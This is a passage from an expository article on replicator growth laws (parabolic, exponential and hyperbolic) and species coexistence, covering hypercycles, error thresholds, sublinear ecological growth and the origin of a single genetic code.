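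Exponential growth also does not guarantee that a replicator will outcompete a parabolic one. Sakref and Rivoire found designs in which a sub-exponential replicator has the advantage when both need the same resource. The equations for a fixed total population show how this can happen. If x is the parabolic replicator's share, its per-copy growth rate is k1/√x, which is never less than k1, while the exponential replicator's rate is always k2. When k1 exceeds k2, the parabolic replicator takes over completely. When k1 is smaller, it persists at a share of (k1/k2)².

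## Parabolic replicators sharing one resource: how many survive

Experiments on competing parabolic replicators are scarce, so theorists rely mostly on models to say how many can live on one resource. In 1989 Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih argued that there is no upper limit, using only the growth law and a fixed total. Later work has kept their central idea, that each kind of replicator slows its own growth, but has restricted their conclusion.

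### The 1989 argument

Two parabolic replicators with a fixed total settle at shares in proportion to the squares of their rate constants, and the same balance extends to any number of kinds (chemists call each kind a species). If φ is the dilution rate, species i holds steady when

x_i = (k_i/φ)²

This amount is positive for every species, however small its rate constant. Because the amounts add up to the fixed total, the share of species i is k_i² divided by the sum of the squares of all the rate constants. Among ten species with rate constants 1 through 10, the fastest would settle at 26% of the total and the slowest at 0.26%. If an eleventh species arrives with a rate constant of 11, it takes 24% of the total and every other share shrinks by the same proportion, but no species disappears.

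A general rule in ecology is that no more species can coexist at a steady state than there are regulating factors, meaning things that affect the species' growth and are affected by the species in turn. Exponential replicators using one raw material have one such factor, so one species survives. Several parabolic replicators can coexist on one raw material without breaking the rule. When strands pair only with their own kind, each species' abundance is a separate regulating factor, so adding a species also adds a factor.

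### Infinite growth at vanishing numbers

The weak point is the growth rate per copy, k_i/√x_i, which goes to infinity as a species becomes rare, so no competitor can eliminate it. At a millionth of its former concentration, each remaining copy would multiply a thousand times as fast. Real strands have a maximum growth rate, because when rare they are at most unpaired all the time, and a free strand copies itself at a finite speed.

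Szathmáry and Gladkih knew part of this. As Meszéna and Szathmáry recount, the 1989 paper already noted that everybody survives only if the strands are concentrated enough to find one another. Stadler and Stadler (2002), in *Molecular Replicator Dynamics*, turned the caveat into a growth law. They wrote down every step of copying by joining two pieces, including the binding of the pieces in either order and the separation of the finished pair, and found that each copy multiplies at the rate

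2α / (1 + √(1 + βx))

Here α is the growth rate in a very dilute solution and β measures how strongly the copies inhibit one another. When βx is small, the rate is α and growth is exponential. When βx is large, the rate is close to 2α/√(βx), which is the parabolic law. The same formula holds for strands made of three or more pieces, and for a different scheme in which DNA copies itself through a triple helix.

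With this law a species survives only if its α exceeds the dilution rate φ, which depends on the whole community, so the slowest species can now die out. For two species with equal β, the slower one persists only if the total concentration is greater than 4q(q − 1)/β, where q is the ratio of the faster α to the slower. In units of 1/β, the total must exceed 0.96 if the rival is 1.2 times as fast, 8 if it is twice as fast, and 360 if it is ten times as fast. Stadler and Stadler calculated the surviving fraction for communities of 10 to 10,000 species and found strong selection in dilute solution and coexistence of nearly all species in what they call a "thick soup".

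Coexistence also depends on how strands decay. In 1999 Shneior and Hanna Lifson argued that species can't coexist once strands break down. Von Kiedrowski, Szathmáry and István Scheuring replied that they can if paired strands break down too. Meszéna and Szathmáry explain why by counting the copies a strand makes in its lifetime. If a strand can't decay while paired, pairing only delays its copying. It still spends the same total time free, so crowding slows a species' growth without stopping it, and the better copier wins. If pairs also decay, pairing uses up part of a strand's lifetime, so crowding reduces the number of copies it makes and species can coexist.

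Suppose nine of a resident's strands are in pairs for each one that is free. By their formula, if pairs decay as fast as free strands, a newcomer that does not pair with the resident can invade with more than 10% of the resident's copying rate. If pairs decay a tenth as fast, it needs more than 53%, and if they do not decay at all, more than 100%. Dilution counts as equal decay, because the outflow removes paired and free strands alike. In simulations of evolution, a "shadow" of slower copiers followed the fastest one as it improved, so directional selection and coexistence took place together.

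### The invasion rule and the zone of exclusion

Both of these treatments lean on simplifications, the commonest being that strands pair and separate much faster than they copy. Kovács and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model free strands of the same species pair with rate constant a, a pair separates at rate b, and a free strand copies itself at rate cr, where r is the concentration of raw material. The new copy starts out attached to its template, so even a rare replicator spends some of its time in pairs. When it is very rare, it grows at the rate

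λ = ½ [√((b + cr)² + 4bcr) − (b + cr)]

The pairing constant a does not appear in λ, because rare strands hardly ever meet. A replicator with separation rate b = 7 and copying rate cr = 3.6 has λ = 2.0, which is lower than both rates because each cycle has to go through both steps.

At a steady state, every resident species grows at the same rate φ, which exactly balances the outflow. A newcomer can establish itself if its λ is greater than φ. The residents' identities, numbers and pairing constants affect whether it can do so only through φ.

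Once established, the newcomer usually raises φ, and every resident whose λ lies between the old value and the new one dies out. Kovács and colleagues call this range the zone of exclusion. If φ rises from 1.5 to 1.7, for instance, a resident with λ = 1.6 dies out, while one with λ = 1.8 becomes scarcer but survives. The zone is wide if the newcomer copies fast, separates easily and does not pair readily. A newcomer that pairs readily can invade just as easily, but it soon inhibits itself and so produces a narrower zone.

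Under this rule, given a fixed library of possible species, the final community is the one with the highest φ, whatever order the species arrive in. Arriving early therefore gives a species no lasting advantage.

### Why crowding raises diversity and plentiful raw material lowers it

Kovács and colleagues simulated ten species with pairing constants between 72.5 and 100 and values of λ between 1.24 and 2.59 at r = 1. Solving their equations for a few conditions gives the number of species that persist:

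| Total concentration of replicators | Raw material r | Surviving species |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.004 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |

Pairing explains the first three rows. In a crowded vessel most strands of the common species sit in pairs, so the community as a whole grows slowly, φ is low, and slow species can survive. As the total falls, strands meet less often, φ rises, and species die out in order of λ, the slowest first. In the most dilute case only the species with λ = 2.59 survives, as in ordinary natural selection.

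The last row shows that more raw material can support fewer species. A strand can enter a pair by meeting another free strand or by making a copy that stays attached, and only the meeting rate depends on how common the species is. When raw material is abundant, copying accounts for most of the pairs, so a rare species gets stuck to its own copies nearly as often as a common one, and the advantage of being rare shrinks. At very high r, copying takes almost no time, so the outcome depends only on the separation rate b, and the species with the highest b excludes the rest.

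This result applies when r rises and the total stays the same. In a reactor with a constant flow, a richer inflow mostly supports a larger population, and Kovács and colleagues find that it raises diversity, as a higher total does. A faster flow acts like a higher r and lowers diversity. The decline with r is not perfectly smooth, because the order of the λ values changes with r, and a species can enter while others leave.

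They also simulated an environment that fluctuated in temperature and resource supply, with new species arriving at a steady rate and with random copying and separation rates. In cool or lean periods, strands paired more, which let mediocre copiers accumulate. Warm or rich periods left only a few of the best. They suggest that such cycles could have helped early evolution explore many sequences and then select good ones.

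### An exponential species among parabolic ones

If a replicator's finished copies never pair again, its a is zero and it grows exponentially at rate λ at any concentration. It can then be at a steady state only when φ equals its λ. Each sub-exponential species settles at the concentration where its growth matches that φ, and this concentration does not depend on the total. The exponential species makes up the rest of the total, so any increase in the total goes entirely to it.

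In the ten-species community, Kovács and colleagues replaced the species with λ = 2.0 by an exponential version with the same copying and separation rates. By the invasion rule, this version excludes the four species whose λ is below 2.0. The other five persist, and by their equations they have a combined concentration of about 0.21 at r = 1. The exponential species therefore makes up 90% of the strands when the total concentration is 2, and 99% when it is 20. Yet it copies more slowly than any of the five and has the lowest λ of the six, and it is the first to die out if the total falls below about 0.21.

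This kind of coexistence is fragile in practice. The sub-exponential species stay at low concentrations while the concentration of the exponential one rises with the resource supply, and a species with few copies can die out by chance. Kovács and colleagues expect that in a variable environment the exponential species would eventually be the only one left.

### When the parabolic species shuts out the exponential one

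Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, reach what seems to be the opposite conclusion. In their model too the replicators consume one raw material in a flow reactor, and the raw material arrives at concentration R0. With rates measured against the dilution rate, an exponential species A1 and a parabolic species A2 follow

dA1/dt = κ1 R A1 − A1
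dA2/dt = κ2 R √A2 − A2
dR/dt = R0 − R − κ1 R A1 − κ2 R √A2

where R is the raw material left in the vessel. Take κ1 = 1 and κ2 = 2. The exponential species grows only if R is above 1, so by itself it can live in any reactor with R0 above 1. The parabolic species by itself settles where 2R = √A2, that is, at A2 = 4R². Everything that flows in ends up either as raw material or as replicator, so

R + 4R² = R0

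Suppose R0 is 3. Then R is 0.75 and A2 is 2.25. A few copies of the exponential species added to the reactor would multiply at rate 0.75 and wash out at rate 1, so they would disappear, although the species could survive in the same reactor on its own. R reaches 1 only when R0 reaches 5, so the parabolic species excludes the exponential one when R0 is between 1 and 5.

When R0 is above 5 the two species coexist, and the numbers agree with those of Kovács and colleagues. R stays at 1 and A2 at 4, and the exponential species takes the remaining R0 − 5. The two species are equal at R0 = 9, and at R0 = 105 the exponential species has 100 of the 104 units of replicator.

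κ1 and κ2 cannot be compared directly, because rate constants for different growth orders have different units. The useful quantity is the concentration at which the two species grow equally fast per copy, which is 4 here. Below that concentration, the parabolic species grows faster per copy, so it can reduce the raw material to a level too low to sustain the exponential species.

The two papers disagree about whether an exponential species can exclude a parabolic one. Sakref and Rivoire find that it never can, whereas Kovács and colleagues find that it excludes every sub-exponential species with a lower λ. The difference again comes from how they model growth at very low numbers. Sakref and Rivoire use the power law, under which a parabolic species can always increase from a small enough number. Kovács and colleagues use explicit pairing, under which a rare strand grows no faster than λ.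 Sakref and Rivoire acknowledge in their discussion that real strands grow exponentially when rare, so an exponential species could exclude them after all. They add that this does not affect their own finding that a parabolic species can exclude an exponential one.

The parabolic species can still exclude the exponential one when Stadler and Stadler's formula replaces the power law, but only if its free strands copy faster than those of its rival. The formula is chosen so that the parabolic species behaves as before at high concentration, and α is its rate constant when rare. The parabolic species then excludes the exponential one at reactor levels from 1 to 5 − 4/α. With α = 3 the upper limit is 3.67, compared with 5 under the power law. With α = 1 the range vanishes, and with α below 1 the exponential species wins at every level at which it can live. The invasion rule of Kovács and colleagues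 implies the same condition. They stress the opposite outcome partly because they compare species that differ only in whether their copies pair, and in that comparison pairing can only be a disadvantage.

In Sakref and Rivoire's model, two sub-exponential species of different order always coexist, but a richer supply increasingly favours the higher-order one. With equal rate constants of 1 and orders of 3/4 and 1/4, the low-order species is about six times as common when the remaining raw material is 0.5, and the high-order species is about six times as common when it is 2. A species with an order above 1 needs more raw material the rarer it is, so a sub-exponential resident can easily keep it out. Once common, it needs very little and is hard to displace, so the outcome depends on which species was there first.

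In chemistry, this weakens the assumption that selection can begin only once exponential replicators exist. A parabolic replicator whose free strands copy quickly can eliminate competitors, and it could have blocked the first exponential replicators. The same physical properties, such as how tightly a template holds its pieces, influence both copying speed and growth order, so improving one may worsen the other.

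### Finite populations

All of these equations treat concentrations as continuous, but a vessel holds whole molecules, and the last few copies can vanish by accident. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, simulated individual strands. Each run started with ten "master" sequences, ten nucleotides long, in equal numbers. The strands paired, separated and copied themselves with occasional errors, and each new copy replaced a randomly chosen strand. The team varied the population size and the spread of copying rates and counted how many masters remained. The figures are averages of 50 runs:

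| Fastest copier relative to slowest | 1,000 strands | 10,000 strands | 100,000 strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 43.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| 10 times | 29.8% | 56.2% | 62.0% |
| 19 times | 25.6% | 48.2% | 59.8% |

Differences this large would normally leave one winner under exponential growth, but under parabolic growth two or three of the ten survived even in the harshest setting, and almost nine survived in the mildest. The simulation counted a master as surviving if it made up at least a thousandth of the population. That threshold is one copy among 1,000 strands but a hundred among 100,000, so the table, if anything, understates the benefit of a large population.

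Besides chance, imperfect self-inhibition caused much of the loss in the table. Strands rich in the bases G and C bind more tightly, so they separate less often and have fewer opportunities to copy. The masters that died out had significantly more G and C than the survivors. Strands of different masters could also pair with each other. When Paczkó and colleagues gave every master the same G and C content and prevented mixed pairs, all ten survived in a population of only 10,000, with negligible fluctuations.

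Copying errors matter for the origin of life because an exponential replicator has an error threshold, an error rate above which mutants swamp the best, or master, sequence and it is lost. Paczkó and colleagues found no such threshold in an infinite parabolic population, where the master sequence persists unless every copy is wrong. But this result depends on a flaw in the square-root law, which makes a sequence's growth rate per molecule infinite as it becomes rare, so the sequence cannot be lost. Simulations of finite populations are a better guide. As the error rate rose from 1% to 15% per base, the fraction of master sequences that survived fell from 65% to 16%, and at 15% their combined share of the population was close to zero. The researchers put the practical threshold near 15%. They cite an average error rate of about 17% for copying RNA without enzymes, which careful choice of the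 nucleotide mixture might bring below 10%.

In a second version of the model, raw material flowed in and strands decayed. With a high inflow, more masters could persist than the four kinds of building block. Cutting the inflow tenfold cut the population about tenfold. At the lowest inflow, with widely differing copying rates and pairs that decayed relatively quickly, only one master survived. This fits Kovács and colleagues' finding that a richer inflow raises diversity by raising the total population.

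### Does sublinear growth explain diverse ecosystems?

Ecologists have recently used the same growth law to explain why rainforests and coral reefs hold so many species. An argument that Robert May published in 1972 had made this diversity hard to explain. Suppose N species are near a steady state, each returns to its normal abundance at a rate of 1 when left alone, and each affects the others at random with a typical strength σ. May showed that the community is stable only if σ√N is less than 1, so with σ = 0.1 it can hold fewer than 100 species. Larger or more strongly linked communities should be unstable, yet naturalists have long observed that communities with many species tend to be steadier than those with few.

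Hatton, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity begets stability*, proposed that the puzzle disappears if a population's growth rises with its biomass (the total mass of its members) raised to a power below 1, which ecologists call sublinear growth. Their model uses a power of about 3/4, estimated from data on biomass and productivity, and makes competition between two species proportional to the product of their biomasses. Competition then excludes no species, and a community becomes more stable as it gains species. They inferred that losing species may speed up the destabilisation of ecosystems.

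The mechanism is the same one that protects rare parabolic replicators. Each new competitor makes the others rarer. A rarer species is less affected by its neighbours in absolute terms, and its own growth pulls it back to its normal abundance more strongly. In the simplest version, where all species are alike and nothing else limits them, the shared steady state is stable only with more than five species. With five or fewer, competition is too weak to contain growth.

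Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking sublinear growth*, argue that species coexist in this model only because vanishingly small populations have an infinite per-capita growth rate, the same artefact that Szathmáry's equation had in the 1980s. They repeated the simulations but made any species with fewer than two individuals die out. Every species had always survived without this threshold, but with it, species went extinct as the starting number of species rose, as they do in classical models. Stable communities containing all their original species became rare, because small communities were unstable and large ones lost species.

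The objection damages only the claim about coexistence, which means that all of a community's species persist. A community can lose many species and still be stable, meaning that it recovers from a disturbance. In the modified simulations, diversity still made the surviving community more stable. Hatton and colleagues had themselves considered a minimum biomass, so the dispute is partly about which result deserves emphasis.

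Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), two of Hatton's co-authors, found another condition in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*. In their model, a species' own growth rises with its abundance to the power α (not the dilute growth rate above), and the harm it suffers from others rises with its abundance to the power β. If α is less than β, more species make the community more stable. If α is greater than β, May's result holds. If α equals β, the community is stable only if each species limits itself more than it limits others, as in the classical theory. In the model of Hatton and colleagues, α is 3/4 and β is 1, so the claim depends on competition not being sublinear as well.

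That question is still open for real organisms. Aguadé-Gorgorió and colleagues point to evidence that competition between trees also rises less than proportionally with biomass. They consider tumours another likely case, because the cells at the surface do both the growing and the competing. In these cases α and β may be equal, and diversity would then bring no special stability. Mazzarisi and Smerlak add that diversity is always destabilising if a species responds only to a weighted sum of all densities, including its own. The same is true of parabolic replicators that pair indiscriminately, because being rare then doesn't protect them.

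Whether populations grow sublinearly at all is also in doubt. Letten (2024), in *We need to talk about (sublinear) density dependence*, notes that many field and laboratory studies report per-capita growth that falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly as density rises, but that standard models of organisms consuming a resource rarely produce this pattern. For the pattern to hold at all densities, consumption would usually have to rise ever faster with the supply, which ecologists regard as unrealistic. It can arise under narrower conditions, such as a steady flow of resources through the system. It may also be partly a product of experimental design. Researchers often stock experiments well above the natural density, where a population can shrink no faster than its death rate, and the resulting flat stretch of data makes the whole curve look sublinear.

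Kovács and colleagues add, from chemistry, that sublinear growth alone does not establish that the species in a forest or a lake will coexist. One must also show that each species limits itself more than it limits the others. Even then, a species persists only if its growth rate when rare exceeds the rate that the established community sets.

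## Hypercycles, the single genetic code and survival of the first

Survival of the first requires replicators with a growth order above 1. The best-known candidate is the hypercycle, a ring of self-copying molecules in which each one speeds up the copying of the next. Eigen introduced the idea in 1971 and developed it with Schuster between 1977 and 1979. They wanted to explain how early molecules could hold enough information for life to begin, and they used the same equations to explain why nearly all living things share one genetic code.

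### A limit on the length of early molecules

The error threshold of exponential replicators also limits how long their sequences can be. Suppose a working sequence copies itself at rate w, its mutants copy themselves at a lower rate m, and copying gets each unit of the chain wrong with probability u. The working sequence survives only if its length is below

ln(w/m) / u

With an error rate of 1% and w 2.7 times m, the limit is about 100 units. The limit grows only with the logarithm of w/m, so even if faster copying raised w to 1,000 times m, the limit would be only about 690 units.

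Orgel's group offered equal amounts of the bases A and G to strands made only of C, which pairs with G, and found one wrong A for every 200 correct Gs. The G–C pair binds more strongly than the A–U pair, so the average error rate must be higher than 0.5%. Eigen and Schuster (1982), in *Stages of Emerging Life*, therefore put the length limit for copying without enzymes at around 100 units or somewhat fewer. According to Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, the shortest RNA enzyme then known to build RNA on a template had 165 units. Accurate copying thus needs a long molecule, which itself needs accurate copying, a circle known as Eigen's paradox.

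Early molecules could have escaped the limit by dividing the information among several short chains. But short chains that grow exponentially on the same raw material compete until only one is left. Eigen and Schuster (1978) showed in *The Hypercycle* that all the chains survive if they form a closed ring in which each chain helps the next one copy itself. Among the networks they studied, only those with such a ring kept all the chains.

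### How the ring works

With a fixed total, the share x_i of each member of the ring changes according to

dx_i/dt = x_i (k_i x_(i−1) − φ)

x_(i−1) is the share of the member that helps member i, k_i measures how effective that help is, and φ is the dilution rate. The last member helps the first, closing the ring. The two shares multiply because each copying event needs one molecule as the template and another as the catalyst.

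In a ring of two, the growth rates per copy are k1 x2 and k2 x1. If member 1 becomes rare, each of its copies has many helpers while each copy of member 2 has few, so member 1 recovers and the shares return to balance. Rarity is therefore an advantage inside the ring, as it is for parabolic replicators. Eigen and Schuster's condition for two replicators to coexist is that each helps the other's copying more than its own. If each helps itself more, one drives out the other, and which one survives depends on the starting shares.

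At the balance point every member grows at the same rate φ, so each member's share is inversely proportional to the rate constant of the help it gives. If three members have rate constants of 1, 2 and 4, their shares are 57%, 29% and 14%, so the most effective helper is the rarest. According to Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, rings of up to four equally effective members settle at steady shares, while the shares in larger rings oscillate. In theory these oscillations can continue for ever, but in a real population a member at its low point may have only a few copies, and if chance removes them the whole ring collapses.

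Because each copying event needs two members, the ring as a whole grows hyperbolically. If C is the total amount and the members keep their balanced shares, free growth follows

dC/dt = K C², with 1/K = 1/k1 + 1/k2 + … + 1/kn

This is the growth equation with p = 2. The ring in the example has K = 0.57. If all n members have the same rate constant k, then K = k/n. Longer rings therefore grow more slowly at the same total, because each member meets fewer of its helpers.

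The order of 2 also depends on concentration. Molecules that can copy themselves without help do so at a rate that doesn't depend on their neighbours, and in a dilute solution this unaided copying dominates. If h is the fraction of copying that relies on help, the local growth order is

p = 1 + h

A hypercycle therefore grows almost exponentially when dilute and approaches hyperbolic growth as it becomes concentrated.

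Eigen and Schuster offered the virus Qβ, which infects bacteria, as a natural example of a simple hypercycle with, in effect, a single member. Its RNA directs the host cell to make a protein, which joins three host proteins to form an enzyme that copies the viral RNA. More RNA yields more enzyme, so each RNA strand multiplies faster as the infection proceeds. They calculated their growth curves from equations rather than measuring them in infected cells. In those equations the enzyme accumulates without breaking down, its amount rises with the square root of the amount of RNA, and the growth order is 3/2. If the enzyme were short-lived, its amount would stay proportional to the RNA and the growth order would be 2.

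### Why an established ring is hard to replace

A ring's total grows like a single hyperbolic replicator, so two separate rings that share a limit compete as the p = 2 equations describe. A newcomer's rate constant must make up for its smaller numbers. A single copy of a new ring competing with a million copies of an established one increases its share only if its K is more than a million times as high. If growth were exponential, the newcomer would need only a slightly higher rate constant and enough luck to survive its first few copyings.

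A million molecules is also a small population. One microlitre of solution at a billionth of a mole per litre holds about 600 million, which raises the required advantage 600-fold. A rival ring also needs at least one copy of every member before it can work at all. Eigen and Schuster concluded that once a hypercycle has won, the chance of a more efficient one replacing it is "practically zero", even with large fluctuations in concentration. They called such outcomes "once for ever" decisions.

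Unaided copying lowers the barrier to invasion. A rare newcomer multiplies at its own unaided rate, so it can invade if that rate exceeds the residents' total rate, including help. If help accounts for nine-tenths of the residents' copying, the newcomer must copy itself unaided more than ten times as fast as they copy unaided. A million-fold barrier therefore arises only if the ring's members hardly copy at all without help.

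A mutant can still replace a member of an established ring. Suppose a mutant of member i receives help from the same helper but uses it better. Both the mutant and the original multiply in proportion to x_(i−1), so the logarithm of their ratio changes at the rate (k_i′ − k_i) x_(i−1). The sign of this rate does not depend on which is more common, so the mutant wins even from a single copy, unless it is lost by chance early on. A ring can also gain a member. In Eigen and Schuster's scheme, the new molecule must receive more help from one member than that member's present successor does, and must help that successor more than the member does.

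Improvements in the help that a molecule gives are harder to select. If a mutant of member 1 becomes a better catalyst for member 2, member 2 benefits and the mutant does not. Eigen and Schuster thought the solution was to enclose the molecules in compartments, such as droplets with a membrane. A mutant's better help then stays inside its own droplet, and the whole droplet multiplies faster. Once-for-ever selection is strongest in a well-mixed, concentrated solution. Enclosure weakens it, because a new ring alone in its own droplet does not have to compete with a million residents for help or raw material.

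### Chance and the balls-in-bins theorem

The equations show how a leader keeps its position, but chance can decide which rival becomes the leader while all of them are rare. A theorem in probability describes this early stage using several bins that each start with at least one ball. Balls are added one at a time, and each goes into a bin with probability proportional to the number of balls already there, raised to the power p.

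| Growth order p | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | One bin receives all but finitely many of the balls |
| 1 | The shares settle at lasting values that chance determines |
| Below 1 | The shares become equal |

The proof uses the same sum that produces a finite-time singularity. Let every bin fill independently, with a random waiting time that averages 1/n^p before a bin with n balls receives the next one. The order in which balls arrive across all the bins then follows exactly the rule of the theorem. Starting from one ball, the average time for a bin to receive infinitely many is

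1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + 1/4^p + …

This sum is finite only if p is above 1. In that case every bin would receive infinitely many balls within a finite time, which differs by chance from bin to bin. When the first bin gets there, the others hold only finitely many balls, so from some point in the sequence onward every ball goes to the winner.

Exact values show how early the winner is usually decided. If p = 2 and two equally strong bins start with one ball each, the first new ball is equally likely to land in either, and the bin that receives it goes on to take over in 88% of cases. At three balls to one, the figure is 98%. If one bin attracts balls 1.2 times as strongly as the other, the weaker bin still takes over 41% of the time from a start of one ball each. At p = 1, the stronger bin's share always tends to 100%. If the bins are equally strong at p = 1, any final split is equally likely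 from that same start, and the split hardly changes after the first thousand balls.

Chance matters much less once the numbers are large. If two equally strong bins hold about a million balls each and p is 2, a bin with a lead of 2,000 balls (0.2%) wins about 99% of the time. So hyperbolic competition between molecules has an early phase, in which a slower copier can easily get ahead by luck, and a later phase, in which its lead is almost certain to last. The theorem does not cover extinction, because balls never leave their bins, whereas in a flow reactor the loser's last copies would wash out.

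### Parasites, and whether space can keep them out

In 1979 John Maynard Smith objected that the help in a hypercycle is altruistic, as Mariano and Fontanari recount. A molecule that speeds up the copying of its neighbour gains nothing by it, so selection does not preserve the ability. A mutant that takes help from the ring but gives none is a parasite.

Szostak and colleagues give the traditional reply that the ring's own members grow faster than exponentially and so outgrow parasites. This is true only of weak parasites. A parasite that draws on member 1 competes directly with member 2 for the same help, and the logarithm of the ratio of parasite to member 2 changes at a rate proportional to the difference between their rate constants. A parasite that uses the help less well than member 2 disappears, but one that uses it better displaces member 2, however few copies it starts with, and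 the ring breaks.

Strong parasites are likely to arise, because a molecule that no longer has to do anything useful can become shorter and quicker to copy. In experiments that Sol Spiegelman began in the 1960s, researchers copied the RNA of the Qβ virus in test tubes with the virus's copying enzyme and repeatedly moved some of the product to fresh solution. Szilágyi and colleagues report that the functional sequence was gone by the fourth transfer. The RNA eventually shrank to about a fifth of its original length and replicated 15 times as fast.

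A mutation can also redirect help. If member 1 of a four-member ring starts helping member 3 instead of member 2, member 2 drops out and a ring of three remains. With equal rate constants, K rises from k/4 to k/3, so the shorter ring outgrows the longer one and the information in member 2 is lost. Repeated shortcuts would bring the ring's information back towards the small amount it was supposed to increase.

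Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg found a partial defence against parasites in 1991, when they simulated a hypercycle on a grid where molecules could help only their neighbours. The members formed rotating spirals, with each member growing into the area where its helper was plentiful. New copies spread outwards from the centre of a spiral, so a parasite that arose elsewhere drifted to the edge and died out. A parasite placed exactly at the centre could kill the spiral, but neighbouring spirals then took over its space. Rings of more than four members also survived in this arrangement.

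The defence has drawbacks. According to Szilágyi and colleagues, shortcuts still win on the grid, and versions of the model with continuous concentrations form fewer spirals and are more open to parasites. Szostak and colleagues add that the spirals turn more slowly as the ring gains members, which favours smaller rings. The spirals also hinder useful new molecules, which, like parasites, persist only if they arise near the centre.

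Compartments may make the hypercycle unnecessary. In 1987 Szathmáry and László Demeter proposed the stochastic corrector model, in which several kinds of template compete inside each droplet and droplets with a good mixture multiply faster. When a droplet divides, its contents split at random, and some of the daughters get a good mixture again. Simulations showed that this is enough to keep different templates together even if they don't help copy each other. Later work found that a hypercycle in compartments is more sensitive to harmful mutations than a simple package of competing genes. Szostak and colleagues note that such packages do not solve the length limit that motivated the hypercycle.

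Szilágyi and colleagues conclude that the hypercycle fails to explain how early life stored information and that "it is time to put this model to rest". Their case is strong on whether the ring's members can survive together. It does not affect the arithmetic of replacement, which holds for any separate competitors with a growth order above 1. But rejecting the hypercycle removes the main proposed example of such competitors in early chemistry.

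### Experiments on hyperbolic replicators

Many systems published as hypercycles are not hypercycles, an error that Szathmáry addressed in 2013 in *On the propagation of a conceptual error concerning hypercycles and cooperation*. The error confuses making a molecule with helping it to copy itself. A ring in which each member makes the next from raw material, like the cross-copying RNA enzymes of Lincoln and Joyce, grows only exponentially. In a hypercycle, each member helps the next to copy itself, so the next must already be present as a template.

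The same distinction applies to the best-known experiment on cooperating RNA. In 2012 Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues used an RNA enzyme that can assemble itself from its own fragments, and altered the short sequence that determines which fragments it will join. Some versions then assembled copies of themselves, while others assembled a different version, which in turn assembled another. The self-assembling versions grew faster when the two groups were grown separately, but the cooperative network outgrew them in a mixture. Szostak and colleagues, who cite Szathmáry's paper, classify this network as a collectively autocatalytic set. The experiment is good evidence that cooperation can beat selfish assembly, but it does not show growth of order 2.

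Szostak and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an experimental demonstration of a hypercycle was still lacking. In December 2023 Sakref and Rivoire wrote that no self-copying molecule had been shown experimentally to grow faster than exponentially. As of that date, survival of the first was a mathematical result with no laboratory example among molecules. To demonstrate it convincingly, experimenters would have to go beyond a steep growth curve by starting the same two replicators in different proportions, under a shared limit, and finding that the winner changed with those proportions.

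### Once-for-ever selection as the origin of one genetic code

The genetic code is the table by which cells translate genes into proteins. Each group of three bases, called a codon, stands for one of 20 amino acids or for a stop signal. The 64 codons could be assigned in an enormous number of ways, yet nearly all known life uses the same table, with small variations. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that the code was a "frozen accident". In his account, once cells depended on many proteins, any change to the table would alter most of them at once, so the code could no longer change, and all later life inherited it.

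Crick's account explains why the code stayed the same after the last common ancestor of all life, but not why no other code survived from earlier times. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* points out that if translation arose several times in different collections of early genes, there must have been many codes at first.

Eigen and Schuster attribute the single genetic code to once-for-ever selection. In their account, translation began with a small set of RNA molecules, at least one for each amino acid in use. They suggested that the first four amino acids were glycine, alanine, aspartic acid and valine, which are also the most abundant in simulations of chemistry on the early Earth. At first the four RNAs could have persisted as close mutants of one another. But once the system made a protein that sped up copying, the copying rates would have changed, and the RNAs would have needed something to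 keep their proportions in balance. A hypercycle does this because each RNA's protein speeds up the copying of the next RNA in the cycle.

The first ring to become common would then have grown hyperbolically and excluded every later one, along with any code that a later ring used. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry call this fixation by "survival of the most common". An early lead would have been enough for a code to win, even if it was not the best one.

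The same reasoning may apply to the handedness of biological molecules. Many of them can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses only one form of each. Mirror-image molecules have identical rate constants in ordinary chemistry, so hyperbolic competition between them would depend only on which form was more common at the start. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry use these molecules as their example of equal efficiencies. By the balls-in-bins theorem, even a chance excess in the first few copies could determine which form wins.

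The evidence for this explanation is thin. Once-for-ever selection predicts a single code, but ordinary exponential competition also leaves one winner. Only once-for-ever selection predicts that better codes failed because they came late, and no trace of a failed code survives to confirm this. The code is also far from arbitrary. Codons that differ by one base tend to stand for chemically similar amino acids, so a single copying error does less damage. By one measure of similarity, only about one random code in a million does as well. A ring could have improved its code after winning, since mutations inside an established ring can still spread, but the growth law alone does not explain why the code is so good.

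### One shared code among many lineages

Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Collective evolution and the genetic code*, explain how a single code could arise without one lineage winning. Their explanation relies on horizontal gene transfer, in which cells acquire genes from neighbours as well as from parents. Studies of the enzymes that attach amino acids to the RNA molecules used in translation suggest that such transfer was very common in early evolution. A transferred gene is useful only if the recipient reads it roughly as the donor does. A shared code therefore lets cells exchange innovations as well as store them.

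Their first mechanism is competition between pools of innovations. Cells with compatible codes can use one another's new proteins, and a larger community produces more of them, so its members adapt faster. They displace cells with other codes, which makes the community larger still. Vetsigian and colleagues stress that a code gains its advantage from being common, not from being better, and that the only stable result is a universal code. They write no growth equation for this contest, but it has the features of survival of the first, with the number of a code's users growing at an order above 1.

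Unlike in Eigen and Schuster's case, one code can spread while many lineages persist. Cells in the winning community that are adapted to different environments exchange useful genes but keep their separate ways of life. Lineages with incompatible codes may still be displaced. All users of the code benefit from its being common, so the lead belongs to the code rather than to any one of them.

A second mechanism lets even cells with rare codes survive. When a cell takes in a foreign gene, it benefits from changes to its own code that let it read the gene more accurately, so its code shifts towards the donor's. Early proteins had to tolerate many translation errors, so a gene from a cell with a somewhat different code could still be useful. Today even a small change in the code severely hinders gene transfer, according to *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, so convergence would have been easiest while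 translation was still crude.

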